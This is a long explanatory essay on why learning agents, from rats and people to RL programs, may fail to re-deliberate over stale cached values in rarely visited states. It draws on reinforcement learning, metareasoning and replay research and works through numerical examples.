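# Why an agent may fail to reconsider its stored values in the states it rarely visits

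## What does an agent store, and what tells it to think again?

In artificial intelligence and neuroscience, an agent is anything that observes its situation, acts, and fares better or worse as a result, such as an animal, a person, or a program that plays chess. Few agents can work out the consequences of every option before every act. Most of the time they rely on stored estimates, learned from experience, of how good their options are, and they only occasionally plan afresh.

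Such an agent needs some way to tell when planning again is worth the effort, and it may have to learn this from experience too. It has the least experience in the situations it rarely meets, so both its stored estimates and its judgment about when to plan again are likely to be poor there. It may therefore keep using an outdated estimate where a little planning would have helped most.

### How experience builds a cached value

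The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward rather than from demonstration. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, describes a loop in which the agent is in some *state* and takes an *action*, and the environment returns a *reward* (a number) and a new state. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over time. Jensen's running example is a small grid called cliffworld, where the agent loses 1 point for each ordinary step, loses 100 if it walks off a cliff, and gains 50 if it reaches the goal. Nearly every square gives the same reward of −1, so one square is better than another because of where it leads. The *value* of a state is therefore the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards.

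An everyday case has the same structure. A woman goes to the market every Friday to buy cheese from a stall that takes only cash, and on the way she stops at a cash machine. The stop costs her 1 point of trouble. Reaching the market with cash in hand is worth 9 points to her, and reaching it without cash is worth nothing. She is new to the neighbourhood and so far rates the stop at only 4. The standard way to revise such a figure is the temporal-difference update:

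new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the stored value of the current state, r is the reward just received, and V(s′) is the stored value of the next state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. With α at 0.1 and no discounting, the bracket comes to −1 + 9 − 4 = 4, so the stored value rises by 0.4, to 4.4. The following Friday the bracket is 3.6 and the value rises to 4.76. Each visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the correct value, 8, so the stored value is about 6.6 after ten Fridays and about 7.5 after twenty.

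The result is a *cached value*, a stored estimate of how good an action or state is. The agent learns it from past experience and uses it without working out the consequences again. An agent can store values for actions by nearly the same rule. From here on, the woman has two action values, 8 for the detour by the cash machine and 0 for going straight to the market. Neither value includes any information about cheese or why she needs cash.

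The cheese has *intrinsic value* for her because she wants it for its own sake, while the cash machine has only *instrumental value* because it leads to the cheese. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz describes recent work on which the brain may represent both the instrumental value of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes, but argues that identifying a person's values with either one is incomplete. The distinction doesn't affect the woman's habit, because a cached value of 8 has the same effect on where she walks whether it was originally instrumental or intrinsic.

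### Deliberation, and why agents ration it

In *deliberation*, or planning, the agent calculates the same quantity by using a model of the world to work out what would follow from each action. The woman can reason that the detour takes 1 off her reward but gets her the cheese, for a total of 8, while going straight gets her nothing.

Now suppose that last Friday she saw a card reader on the stall's counter. If she evaluated the options again, going straight would be worth 9 and the detour 8, but her cached values are still 0 and 8. The 0 has become a *stale value*, one that was once accurate but no longer matches the world or the agent's aims. Although she knows about the card reader, she still walks to the cash machine. Because she never goes straight, she never finds out that the 0 is wrong, so it doesn't change.

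Laboratory rats do something similar. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unwanted by pairing it with illness. After moderate training the rat stops pressing, but after long overtraining it may continue. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, in *Deciding How To Decide*, interpret the continued pressing as the result of a decision not to deliberate, because the expected benefit was too small to justify it. In the models they review, this is a reasonable choice for an overtrained rat, since its cached values should be well calibrated after so many trials. The lever is also a very familiar state for the rat. Stale values can therefore occur in familiar states too, so any special trouble with rare states must come from how long a stale value survives there and how badly the agent judges whether it needs to think.

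The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with how far ahead an agent looks, so deliberating every time is often impractical, even though it would be simplest. In Jensen's cliffworld simulations, the planning program learned a good route in fewer episodes than the program that cached values through temporal-difference updates, but it used much more computer time per episode. When Jensen moved the goal at episode 40 and gave the planning program the new rewards, it soon took a new route, while the caching program had no comparable way to adapt. Many systems mix the two methods by planning a few steps ahead and using cached values for whatever lies beyond, so the accuracy of those values limits how good their plans can be.

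### The value of computation

How much is a piece of thinking worth? The usual answer goes back to work by Russell and Wefald in 1991. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the decision from a piece of deliberation, minus its cost. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ E[U(a) | b′] − maxₐ E[U(a) | b] ] − cost(c)

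Here c is the computation, b the agent's beliefs before it, b′ its beliefs afterwards, and U(a) the utility of action a. The outer bracket contains the value of the action the agent would pick after thinking, minus the value of the action it would pick now. The agent should run the computation with the highest value, or stop thinking and act if none has a positive value.

Suppose that before thinking, the woman believes there is a 20% chance she would discover that going straight is worth 9, and an 80% chance she would confirm that it is worth 0. The detour is worth 8 either way, and she takes it if she acts now. If she thinks first, she expects to get 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.2, an average improvement of 0.2. If the time and attention this takes are worth 0.1, the value of computation is +0.1 and she should think.

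If she put the chance at one in a hundred instead of one in five, the expected improvement would fall to 0.01 and the value of computation to −0.09, so by the formula she should walk to the cash machine without thinking further. But the card reader is there, and a moment's thought would have gained her a full point for a tenth of a point's effort. The arithmetic is correct, but it uses her beliefs about what thinking might turn up, and those beliefs are inaccurate. An agent that is confidently wrong about a state will therefore calculate that it has little reason to reconsider it.

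Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, shows that the expected improvement from a single computation is never negative before subtracting the time and effort it takes, because the agent can always ignore what it finds and do what it was going to do. Tuisov also distinguishes improvement from information. The woman could spend an hour recalling everything she knows about cheese and learn a good deal, none of which bears on the cash machine. Finally, the paper separates a one-step value, which assumes that the agent acts immediately after the computation, from a full value, which includes the benefit of any further thinking the computation makes possible. The one-step value is easier to calculate but can be too low. Remembering the card reader may change nothing until she also remembers that she has her card with her, so either thought looks worthless when she evaluates it alone.

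Tuisov's framework covers procedures that compute first and then return one decision, not deliberation interleaved with action. It therefore fits a single visit to a state better than repeated visits, where thinking during one visit might also improve later choices.

### The regress

To apply the formula, the woman would have to list what she might discover, put a probability on each discovery, and weigh the result against the value of her time. That is more work than thinking about the cash machine. It also raises the original question again, since she could ask whether working out whether to think is itself worth her time.

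Boureau and colleagues call this an infinite regress. They find it particularly awkward because the higher decision was supposed to determine whether the agent could simplify the lower one. *Decision, Inference, and Information* traces the regress to early models that treated agents as ideal reasoners who could deliberate without limit about their own decisions.

*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) builds a series of decision problems one level at a time. Suppose you are deciding how much to save for retirement this year. In the basic problem, D0, the options are sums of money. But you could first deliberate about the sum, so a fuller problem, D1, adds the ways of deliberating as options. D2 adds ways of thinking about which way of deliberating to use, and D3 extends the series by the same reasoning. Each problem seems to improve on the previous one just as D1 improved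 on D0. The effort needed to solve them rises steeply with the level while the benefit soon shrinks, and it becomes unclear which problem a person with limited time is facing, or whether any choice counts as rational.

Some theorists look for a limit to which the series of deliberation problems converges, and call an act rational if the best option at the limit leads to it. Thorstad objects that long or infinite chains of problems have little to do with a limited agent's situation. Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and doing what is good enough. Thorstad replies that the permission to stop itself needs an argument, and that even "good enough" requires a standard and an order of search, which one could deliberate about further. Thorstad instead judges each level separately, treating how to act as one problem and how to deliberate as another. Limited agents probably face only the first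 few levels, and it is rational for them not to deliberate at all at a level as high as the twelfth.

On Thorstad's view, a person can manage their thinking rationally and still act irrationally. Any policy that saves effort will sometimes fail to catch a bad shortcut, and the only way to catch every one is to deliberate every time, which takes too much effort. A single failure to deliberate when it was needed is therefore no evidence of a bad policy. Repeated failures concentrated in one kind of state would be more worrying.

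Thorstad's solution concerns what is rational, but an agent still needs a mechanism. Exact calculation is a poor candidate. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (2024) notes that deciding what to compute is always at least as hard as solving the underlying problem. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), perfect reasoning about reasoning would probably do worse than none in many settings, because a good reasoner reaches the same solution without it and with less computation. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* reports that one founder of the field eventually abandoned the approach because it required so much computation.

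An agent's *metacontroller* decides whether to act on cached values or to deliberate. In practice, instead of computing the value of computation, it can look up a *deliberation estimate*, a learned, stored guess at what deliberating is worth in the current state. The lookup takes very little computation, so the agent doesn't need to deliberate about whether to do it, and this stops the regress of deliberating about deliberation.

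Boureau and colleagues suggest that the brain might roughly estimate the net benefit of thinking by subtracting the average reward rate from controllability. The average reward rate approximates the reward forgone per unit of time spent thinking, and controllability is how much better a careful choice does than a random one. An organism can estimate both from experience and carry the estimates from one task to another. Boureau and colleagues connect this to learned helplessness, in which animals that have repeatedly faced situations they could not control become passive in later tasks too. On that reading, the animals have learned that careful choice makes no difference and apply this lesson to tasks where it may be false. *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control* offers a more detailed model of how people might learn to estimate the benefit of thinking.

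The stored estimate of the value of thinking stops the regress, but it can be undertrained or stale, just like the cached value of an action.

### "Cached" and "amortized"

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* illustrates a cache with a short program that computes the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each the sum of the two before) and saves each result for reuse. If a 6 replaces the saved 5, the program computes the next number as 9. Anyone can spot the error, because 6 is not 2 + 3.

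The LessWrong discussion *In practice minds mostly seem to converge on quite similar latents* applies this to agents that save instrumental values. The matching local test is the Bellman equation, which requires a state's value to equal the immediate reward plus the value of what comes next. The woman's 8 passes, since −1 + 9 = 8. One reply adds that an agent computes most of its cached values from other cached values, so an error in one can spread to others. Running the test itself takes a little deliberation, and something has to prompt it.

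In the same discussion, the writer Gwern objects to the word "cached" and prefers "amortized". A cache suggests stored knowledge, but a trained neural network has usually learned something closer to a way of doing things. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, explains that an amortized system uses a lot of computation once, in training, to learn a function from situations to answers. Each answer then takes only a single pass through the network, which requires little computation. How well the system does in a new situation depends on its training data and on how the function generalizes.

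A neural network therefore has no separate entry for the cash machine that one could look up, date or delete. It computes the values of all states from the same weights, so training on one state shifts the values of others. This can help with a rarely visited state, because the network estimates its value from similar states, where a table would hold a blank or an old number. It can also make the estimate less accurate, if the similarity is superficial or if training on common states overwrites what the network had learned about the rare one. "Cached value" is still a convenient name, but for a network it means the number the weights currently produce.

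### The argument in three steps

The *visitation frequency* of a state is the share of time steps that an agent spends in it.

1. Rarely visited states have the worst cached values. An agent revises a value mainly by visiting the state, and few visits mean few corrections. One of Jensen's cliffworld programs always started in the same corner. By the end of training its values near its usual route were close to the best possible, while it had not learned the values of distant squares that it seldom or never reached.
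2. Rarely visited states also have the least trained deliberation estimates. If the agent learns from experience where thinking pays, then a state it seldom enters has given it few chances to learn that thinking pays there.
3. So in rarely visited states the agent may *under-deliberate*, meaning that it acts on a cached value when deliberating would have been worth its cost.

A *joint failure* is a visit on which the cached value is wrong and the deliberation estimate is too low to trigger deliberation. Either fault alone does less damage. If the estimate is sound, the agent deliberates and can correct a wrong value. An estimate that is too low only makes the agent skip deliberation it did not need, provided the cached value is right.

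The "may" in the third step is necessary because a poorly trained estimate can be too high as easily as too low. If it is too high, the agent thinks more than it needs to in rarely visited states and wastes some time. The conclusion therefore needs a reason why the estimate would be too low, at least often enough to matter. It also needs an answer to the natural objection that an agent can notice when it is unsure and think harder then, as the simulated rat in *The Mixed Instrumental Controller* does by storing an uncertainty beside each cached value.

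The parts of the argument belong to separate literatures, and a full statement of it is hard to find. Research on reinforcement learning has studied how cached values depend on visits, and research on metareasoning has studied what a computation is worth. As of 2018, according to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, work on metareasoning either dealt with problems that have no states or treated problems with states as if they had none. Such work could not address rarely visited states, which is one reason the two literatures have not been combined more often. Another is that, as Jensen observes, later work on the rational use of limited resources has often described agents that already behave optimally, with less attention to how they learn to do so.

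## Why do stored values go wrong in rarely visited states?

A stored value can be wrong because the agent never learned it well or because the world changed after the agent learned it. In *Exploring replay*, Antonov and Dayan (2025) attribute an animal's uncertainty about its surroundings to the same two causes. Rare visits make both problems worse, but only the agent's initial ignorance diminishes over time.

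Random error in a stored value shrinks slowly when the agent rarely visits the state. Suppose the reward in each state varies from visit to visit with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the agent estimates the state's value by averaging the rewards. Over 100,000 time steps, the agent spends 10,000 steps in a state it visits 10% of the time, but only 10 in a state it visits 0.01% of the time. The typical error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so it is about 0.05 points in the common state and 1.6 in the rare one. After ten million steps, the rare state has had 1,000 visits and its error has fallen to 0.16. If nothing ever changed, the agent would eventually have an accurate estimate even for the rare state.

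### How often a value is stale on arrival

Now suppose the world can change, and let h be the chance that a given state's value changes in a given time step. Assume that changes and visits happen at random, independently of each other, and that a single visit brings the cached value fully up to date.

Take the moment when the agent arrives in the state, and go back in time until you reach either the agent's previous visit or a change. If you reach the visit first, the value is current. If you reach a change first, the value is stale. Each step back has a chance h of containing a change and a chance d of containing a visit, so

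P(stale on arrival) ≈ h / (h + d)

The exact denominator is h + d − hd, which allows for a visit and a change in the same step, but the difference is negligible when both rates are small. The table below shows the results for h = 0.001, or one change per thousand steps on average. The last column drops the assumption that one visit is enough and uses the learning rate of 0.1 from the cash machine example, at which seven visits roughly halve an error.

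| Visitation frequency d | Average steps between visits | Chance the value is stale on arrival | Steps needed to halve an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1% | 70 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9% | 700 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 50% | 7,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 91% | 70,000 |

In the bottom row, the world changes about 70 times in the time the agent takes to halve one error. The stored value is therefore little more than an average over past states of the world, which is a decent guess if the world fluctuates around a fixed mean but a poor one if it has drifted away.

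Suppose a time step is a day, and the woman who buys cheese every Friday also shops at a seaside market once every three years. If each market changes about once in a thousand days, what she has learned about the Friday market is out of date on roughly 0.7% of her visits, and what she has learned about the seaside market is out of date on about half of them. The total reward she loses also depends on how many visits she makes, and she makes few to the seaside.

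Running the agent for longer does not help, because the formula depends only on the ratio of h to d. If a state gets a thousand times fewer visits but also changes a thousand times less often, its value is no more likely to be stale. The argument therefore assumes that rarely visited states change more often, relative to their number of visits, than frequently visited ones. This usually seems safe, because a market keeps changing when one customer stays away. The assumption fails where the agent's own visits cause the changes.

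The timing of visits also matters. If the agent visits a state in bursts of ten, years apart, the stored value is probably stale only on the first visit of each burst.

The d in the formula should be defined for each action in a state, because an agent can visit a state often and still go years without trying one of the actions available there. The woman passes the turning to the market every Friday but never goes straight, so d for going straight is 0 and the formula gives a probability of 1.

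### Why training on experience favours common states

A lookup table would at least keep what the agent learned on its ten visits to the rare state apart from everything else. A neural network computes all its values from shared weights, and the usual way of training it puts rare states at a further disadvantage. The standard measure of how badly a network predicts values is

error = Σ d(s) × [V(s) − V̂(s)]²

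where the sum runs over all states, V(s) is the correct value and V̂(s) is the network's. Because of the weight d(s), as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, a network with fewer parameters than there are states gets the frequently visited ones right at the expense of the others. Nobody has to choose this weighting deliberately. An agent that trains on its own experience gets it automatically, because the common states supply most of the examples.

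In an extreme case, a network has one adjustable number, w, which it must use as the value of two states. The common state has d = 0.1 and a correct value of 8, and the rare state has d = 0.0001 and a correct value of 0. The weighted error is smallest when w is about 7.99, which is nearly correct for the common state but almost 8 too high for the rare one. If the correct value of the rare state rose to 4, the best w would increase by only about 0.004.

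In the same toy network, updates from the common state overwrite what the agent learns in the rare one. With a learning rate of 0.1, a visit to the rare state pulls w from 7.99 down to about 7.19. The agent then visits the common state a thousand times, on average, before it returns to the rare one, and fifty of those visits are enough to bring w back to within 0.01 of 8. Real networks have far more parameters and can often represent states separately, so the interference is usually partial, but it still favors the common states.

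Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that choose among a few actions and use one shared internal code to carry them out. They prove that poor fitting can distort the apparent advantage of one action over another by at most the average excess error divided by the smaller of the two actions' shares of the training data. If the average excess error is 0.001, an action with a 10% share can look at most 0.01 points better or worse than it should. For an action with a 0.01% share, the limit is 10 points, which allows almost any mistake.

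The simplest example compresses three features into a two-dimensional code. The agent picks branch S or branch E, and E has a base reward 0.5 higher. An agent that always picks S fits its data best by giving features 1 and 2 the same direction in the code, because it never sees them together. With this code, S earns 0 and E earns −0.5, so the agent has no reason to switch. If it switched and then refitted the code, it would earn 0.5 with the same two dimensions. Occasional visits to E don't help, because the best-fitting code handles E just as badly until E makes up about 38% of the agent's choices.

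The agent may know exactly what E would earn today but misjudge what E would earn after practice, so its cached value isn't quite wrong. This mistake is harder to notice because trying E once confirms that E is worse today.

*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (Sandhu and Parr, 2026) describes a more ordinary failure. Sandhu and Parr trained an agent in Four Rooms, a small grid world, with PPO, a widely used algorithm that changes the agent's behaviour in small steps. The agent overestimated the value of two regions it rarely visited, the bottom room and the leftmost wall, and around the eightieth round of training it forgot much of what it had learned. Its behaviour in those regions got worse and later updates steered it away from them, so it never gathered the data that would have corrected the values. Sandhu and Parr then held the policy under evaluation fixed for the first 30 rounds while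 a separate policy explored the grid. With this change, the agent reached the best possible policy, which is fairly good evidence that the lack of visits had caused the failure.

When an agent changes its behaviour in other states, it may suddenly start to visit often a state it used to visit rarely, while relying on a value it has hardly tested.

### When visiting a state does not correct it

Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) show in *DisCor* that another visit, the remedy discussed so far, is not always enough to correct a bad value. It is enough when an agent makes one choice, collects the reward and is done. Overrating an option then leads the agent to pick it, see the true reward and lower its estimate. Kumar et al. call this *corrective feedback*.

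In longer tasks, the agent updates a state's value towards the reward plus the stored value of the next state. If the next state's value is wrong, repeating the update moves the first state's value closer to a wrong target.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven states, in which the agent starts at the top, goes left or right twice, and receives a reward at the bottom. The agent passes through the top on every attempt but reaches each end point on only some of them, so it corrects the end points' values slowly. Until it does, it uses those inaccurate values to update the values of the states above. The network also treats some states as alike, so a bad update to one state can make another state's correct value wrong. In their simulations, errors grew for long periods in the states the agent visited most.

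They also prove that, for a certain family of tasks, the number of updates needed to reach the correct values grows exponentially with the depth of the task, if the agent reaches them at all. This holds even when the network can represent the correct values almost perfectly and has every possible transition to train on, so the cause isn't a lack of exploration. The values do converge if a lookup table replaces the network.

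The error begins in the rarely visited end points but spreads to the common states that lead to them, which complicates the claim that rare states have the worst values. An agent could encounter the error every day without visiting the end points where it began.

Training harder on the largest errors is also a poor remedy, because those errors may be measured against wrong targets. A method that did this performed poorly on the manipulation tasks where Kumar and colleagues tried it. DisCor instead trains a second network to estimate how much error has built up in each target, and gives less weight to updates whose targets seem unreliable. On a separate benchmark of ten robotic manipulation tasks learned together, this weighting raised the success rate by half compared with the same algorithm without it. After 500,000 steps, the algorithm was making progress on seven of the ten tasks with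 the weighting and three without it.

### When generalization keeps rare values accurate

Shared weights can also keep a rare state's value up to date. Suppose a thousand states each have d = 0.0001, and they all have the same value for the same reason. If the network treats them as one state, a visit to any of them updates them all, so the group has d = 0.1. The chance that the value is stale when the agent arrives falls from 91% to 1%.

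This works only if the features the states share determine their value, and if a change affects all the states together. If card payment spreads to every market in the country, the woman learns something about the seaside market on an ordinary Friday. If only the seaside market switches, her Friday experience gives her a fresh, confident, but wrong estimate for it.

The network also needs enough capacity to represent what differs between rare states and common ones. Shi and colleagues prove that if one shared code can serve every action as well as a code fitted to that action alone, then the best-fitting code ranks the actions correctly, as long as each action has some share of the data, however small. The toy network with a single number fails this condition completely.

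A large network keeps its values from going wrong only in the rare states that resemble common ones in the respects that matter, and its output doesn't show which states those are.

### Updating values offline

An agent can also revise its values while it rests, by applying the ordinary value update to remembered or imagined experiences. This is called *replay*, and it lets the agent act on the improved values later without planning. In rats, *replay* refers to a pattern of activity that researchers can record in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Cells that represent successive places become active again in order, much faster than when the rat ran the route.

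Replay can update stored values using information the agent already has, but it can't gather new information. If the woman replays her Friday walk with the card reader in mind, her value for going straight can rise from 0 towards 9 even though she has never gone straight. But replaying the seaside market as it was three years ago only confirms her old value for it.

What should an agent replay, given that it can't replay everything? Antonov and Dayan build on an influential rule by Mattar and Daw, which ranks possible updates by

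priority = gain × need

The *gain* is the extra reward the agent would collect on each visit to a state because the update improved its choice there. The *need* is the number of visits it expects to make to that state, with later visits counting for less. An update that doesn't change the agent's choices has little or no gain, however surprising it is.

Suppose that, after discounting, the agent counts about a hundred future steps. It expects 10 visits to the state with d = 0.1, and 0.01 visits to the state with d = 0.0001. A correction worth 0.01 points per visit in the common state has a priority of 0.1, while a correction worth 5 points per visit in the rare state has a priority of only 0.05. In Antonov and Dayan's version, the agent stops updating when the best remaining priority falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.06, it would correct the small mistake but not the large one.

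This ranking makes sense for an agent designed to get as much reward as possible from limited effort. But rare states are then updated last, if at all, so offline updating tends to widen the gap between common and rare states.

Once the agent is in the rare state, the need there is at least 1, so the priority of the five-point correction rises from 0.05 to at least 5, and the rule would put that update first. But to make the update then, the agent has to pause and compute, which amounts to deliberation, and whether it pauses depends on its deliberation estimate.

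The original rule also assumes that the agent already knows its environment. Antonov and Dayan extend it to agents that don't, and give the example of two slot machines. One is known to pay out 51% of the time, while the other has an expected rate of 50% but with a lot of uncertainty. The original rule assigns more gain to updating the machine with the known rate. Their extension assigns more to the uncertain one, because the agent might discover that it pays better and then profit from it repeatedly. Uncertainty can therefore raise the gain from updating something the agent has neglected, although that gain is still multiplied by need.

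Surprise, as well as need, might determine which memories are replayed. In *prioritized sweeping*, a method from artificial intelligence that *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* tests in people, an agent that encounters something unexpected in one state updates the values of the states that lead to it. The agent can therefore update a rarely visited state without returning to it, if that state leads somewhere the agent often goes. But something unexpected in the rarely visited state itself can't trigger an update until the agent visits.

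Some evidence also suggests that the brain replays states more strongly when it has visited them less often, the opposite of what need predicts. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 24 people learned two separate "worlds", each with two paths of three pictures leading to a reward that drifted over time. The worlds alternated unpredictably over 144 trials while the researchers recorded brain activity with magnetoencephalography. In the seconds after people saw their reward, their brains replayed the other world's paths backwards, more strongly the less often that world had come up recently. Replay of the current world showed no such pattern. After strong replay of the other world, people's next choices there followed their estimated values more consistently.

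Schapiro, McDevitt and colleagues (2018) found something similar with brain imaging in *Human hippocampal replay during rest prioritizes weakly learned information*. People studied 15 objects and then rested. During the rest, the hippocampus more often replayed the objects they had remembered less well. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* goes further, explaining many findings about replay through principles of memory alone, without assuming that replay serves to improve behaviour.

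If brains do favour neglected memories, rare states are better off than gain and need would suggest. It is hard to tell how much better from Wimmer and colleagues' study, because "rare" in their task meant that a world had not come up much in the last few trials. Both worlds were sure to return soon, so the need for both stayed high. A state with d = 0.0001 is much rarer than that. The replay they measured was also of the paths, which never changed, and it was unrelated to how surprising the reward had been. This kind of replay seems to keep old knowledge from fading, so it could keep the woman's memory of the seaside market vivid while leaving it three years out of date.

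### But isn't it the familiar habit that outlives its purpose?

The best-known experiments on outdated values seem to contradict this, because overtrained rats are the ones that keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the design, called *outcome devaluation*. While the rat is away from the lever, the experimenters put it off the food by making it nauseous or letting it eat its fill. They then return it to the lever and count its presses.

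That final phase explains part of the result. The experimenters deliver no food during it so that they can test how the rat uses what it already knows, without new learning affecting the result. This removes the advantage that a common state normally has, which is that frequent visits correct its value quickly. If the lever still produced the unwanted food, then at a learning rate of 0.1 about twenty presses would remove 88% of the difference between the old value and the new one, and a rat at a familiar lever could make those presses quickly. In a state with d = 0.0001, twenty visits take 200,000 steps.

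The experimenters cause a change and then test the animal before any visit can renew the stored value, so stored values are stale in common and rare states alike. The experiment therefore measures how an animal behaves when a value is stale, whereas h/(h + d) is the chance that the value is stale on an ordinary visit.

The effect of overtraining is also less reliable than its reputation suggests, particularly in people. De Wit and colleagues failed to produce it in five attempts. In one experiment, 74 students learned to avoid mild shocks by pressing foot pedals, with either 2 or 33 practice trials per signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, and the students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, compared one day of training with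 three days in 107 people and also found no difference. They reanalysed two earlier studies as well, and found that people who looked habitual were often people for whom the devaluation had not worked, and pressing for a snack they still wanted isn't evidence of a stale value.

By contrast, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with a mobile game made people less sensitive to devaluation, and *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports an overtraining effect within a session of about an hour. Results in rats vary too. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, the animals still pressed less for alcohol they had just had access to, even after at least 100 training sessions. The effect seems to occur in some tasks but not others, and it's not yet clear why.

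The objection is partly right. When overtraining has its effect, practice makes the animal less inclined to reconsider, and just after a change a familiar habit may well be harder to break than an unfamiliar one. The disadvantage of rare states appears over a longer period, because the visits that would gradually correct the old value are so far apart.

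## Why would the estimate of whether to think again fail in the same states?

An agent that learns from experience whether to think again has even less data for that estimate than for its cached values. It is less clear whether the shortage makes the agent think too little or too much.

### A model of how people learn when to think

The clearest example of a stored estimate of whether to deliberate comes from the *learned value of control* model, which Lieder, Shenhav, Musslick and Griffiths set out in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*. Cognitive control is the ability to override an automatic response, and a *control signal* sets how strongly to do so. In a simple case, the signal sets how hard a person suppresses the urge to read a word when the task is to name the colour of its ink. A control signal can also start a planning strategy, so the model covers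 deliberation too. People often have to override a habit within a fraction of a second, which is too little time to work out how valuable control would be. In the model, the brain therefore predicts this value from features of the situation.

For a single control signal c, the prediction is

LVOC(s, c) = w₀ + Σ aₖfₖ(s) + b·c + Σ wₖfₖ(s)·c − cost(c) − v·T

Each fₖ(s) is a feature of the state, such as whether it is a market. T is the response time, cost(c) is the effort of exerting control, and the agent learns the weights w₀, aₖ, b, wₖ and v. Let c be 1 if the agent deliberates and 0 if it acts on its cached values. The first two terms are then the same either way and drop out of the comparison, which leaves the deliberation estimate:

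D(s) = b + Σ wₖfₖ(s) − extra cost of deliberating, including time

The agent estimates that it should deliberate if D(s) is positive. The weight b is the general value of deliberation, and each wₖ adjusts this value for one feature.

The model stores a probability distribution over the weights and revises it by Bayes' rule after each experience e:

P(w | e₁, …, eₜ) ∝ P(w | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁) × P(eₜ | w)

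An experience consists of the state, the control signal the agent used, the reward, the response time and the next state. To choose a control signal, the agent draws k random sets of weights from the distribution, averages them, and picks the signal with the highest predicted value under that average. Lieder and colleagues used k = 2 in their simulations.

The model fits five experiments reasonably well. In one, people searched for a T among Ls, each letter inside a coloured circle. During training the T was always in the green circle, and people found it faster and faster. When it began to appear in any of the circles, they were slow to find it outside the green one. In another, people learned that pictures of certain animals usually had the wrong name printed on them, and they then exerted more control on new pictures of the same species. People also seem to learn when to reason through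 consequences. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* tests this idea for moral decisions in four experiments.

### What the model predicts for an unfamiliar state

The woman from the earlier example shops at a local market every Friday and at a seaside market once every three years. Her stored value is stale on about 0.7% of Fridays and on half of her seaside visits. If deliberating always loses her 0.1 points but gains her 3 when the value is stale, its average net gain is about 0.02 − 0.1 = −0.08 points on a Friday and 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 points at the seaside.

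She represents the states by two features, "market" and "seaside", and for simplicity b is 0. She has learned a weight of 0.02 for "market" from many Fridays. She has never deliberated at the seaside, so her weight for "seaside" still has its initial mean of 0 and standard deviation of 0.5. Her deliberation estimate for the seaside market is therefore 0.02 + 0 − 0.1 = −0.08, the same as for a Friday. If she follows her best guess, she won't deliberate and will lose an average of 1.4 points per visit.

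How much would one observation help? The gain at the seaside is either 0 or 3 points, so it has a standard deviation of 1.5. After n observations, the rule for combining them with her starting point gives

weight for "seaside" = n / (n + 9) × (average gain observed − 0.02)

where the 9 is the variance of the gain, 2.25, divided by the variance of her starting guess, 0.25. If she deliberates once and gains 3 points, the weight rises to about 0.3 and her deliberation estimate to +0.22, which is enough to make her deliberate next time. If she deliberates and finds that nothing has changed, the estimate stays at about −0.08. One lucky observation would be enough, but she has to deliberate to get it.

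### Deliberating is the only way to learn what it is worth

Each time an agent visits a state, it learns something about the cached value of the action it takes, but it learns how much deliberation would have gained only if it deliberates. If it deliberates on 10% of visits, then on average it observes the benefit 100 times in 1,000 visits to a common state and once in 10 visits to a rare state. The chance that it never observes the benefit in those 10 visits is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

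Even this assumes that the woman can observe her gain directly, by comparing her new choice with the one she would otherwise have made. The learned value of control model records only the reward that followed, so it has to estimate the gain by comparing rewards from visits with and without deliberation. If rewards vary by 5 points from visit to visit, this estimate is typically off by 0.53 points after 1,000 visits and 5.3 points after 10. A cached value that averages the same 10 rewards is typically off by 1.6 points.

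The deliberation estimate can also become stale. The earlier formula, h/(h + d), still applies, except that d is now the rate of visits with deliberation. If h = 0.001 and the agent visits a state once in a thousand steps, the cached value is stale on 50% of visits. If the agent deliberates on 10% of those visits, the deliberation estimate is stale on 91% of visits. That last figure may be too high, because the benefit of deliberating can be more stable than the values themselves. The seaside market may change every few years, but it remains worth checking for changes.

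The 10% rate is probably too high for a state where the agent's estimate is low. If the agent deliberates on only 1% of its visits there, it has a 90% chance of getting no observations in 10 visits. If it stops deliberating, it can no longer find out what it misses by not doing so.

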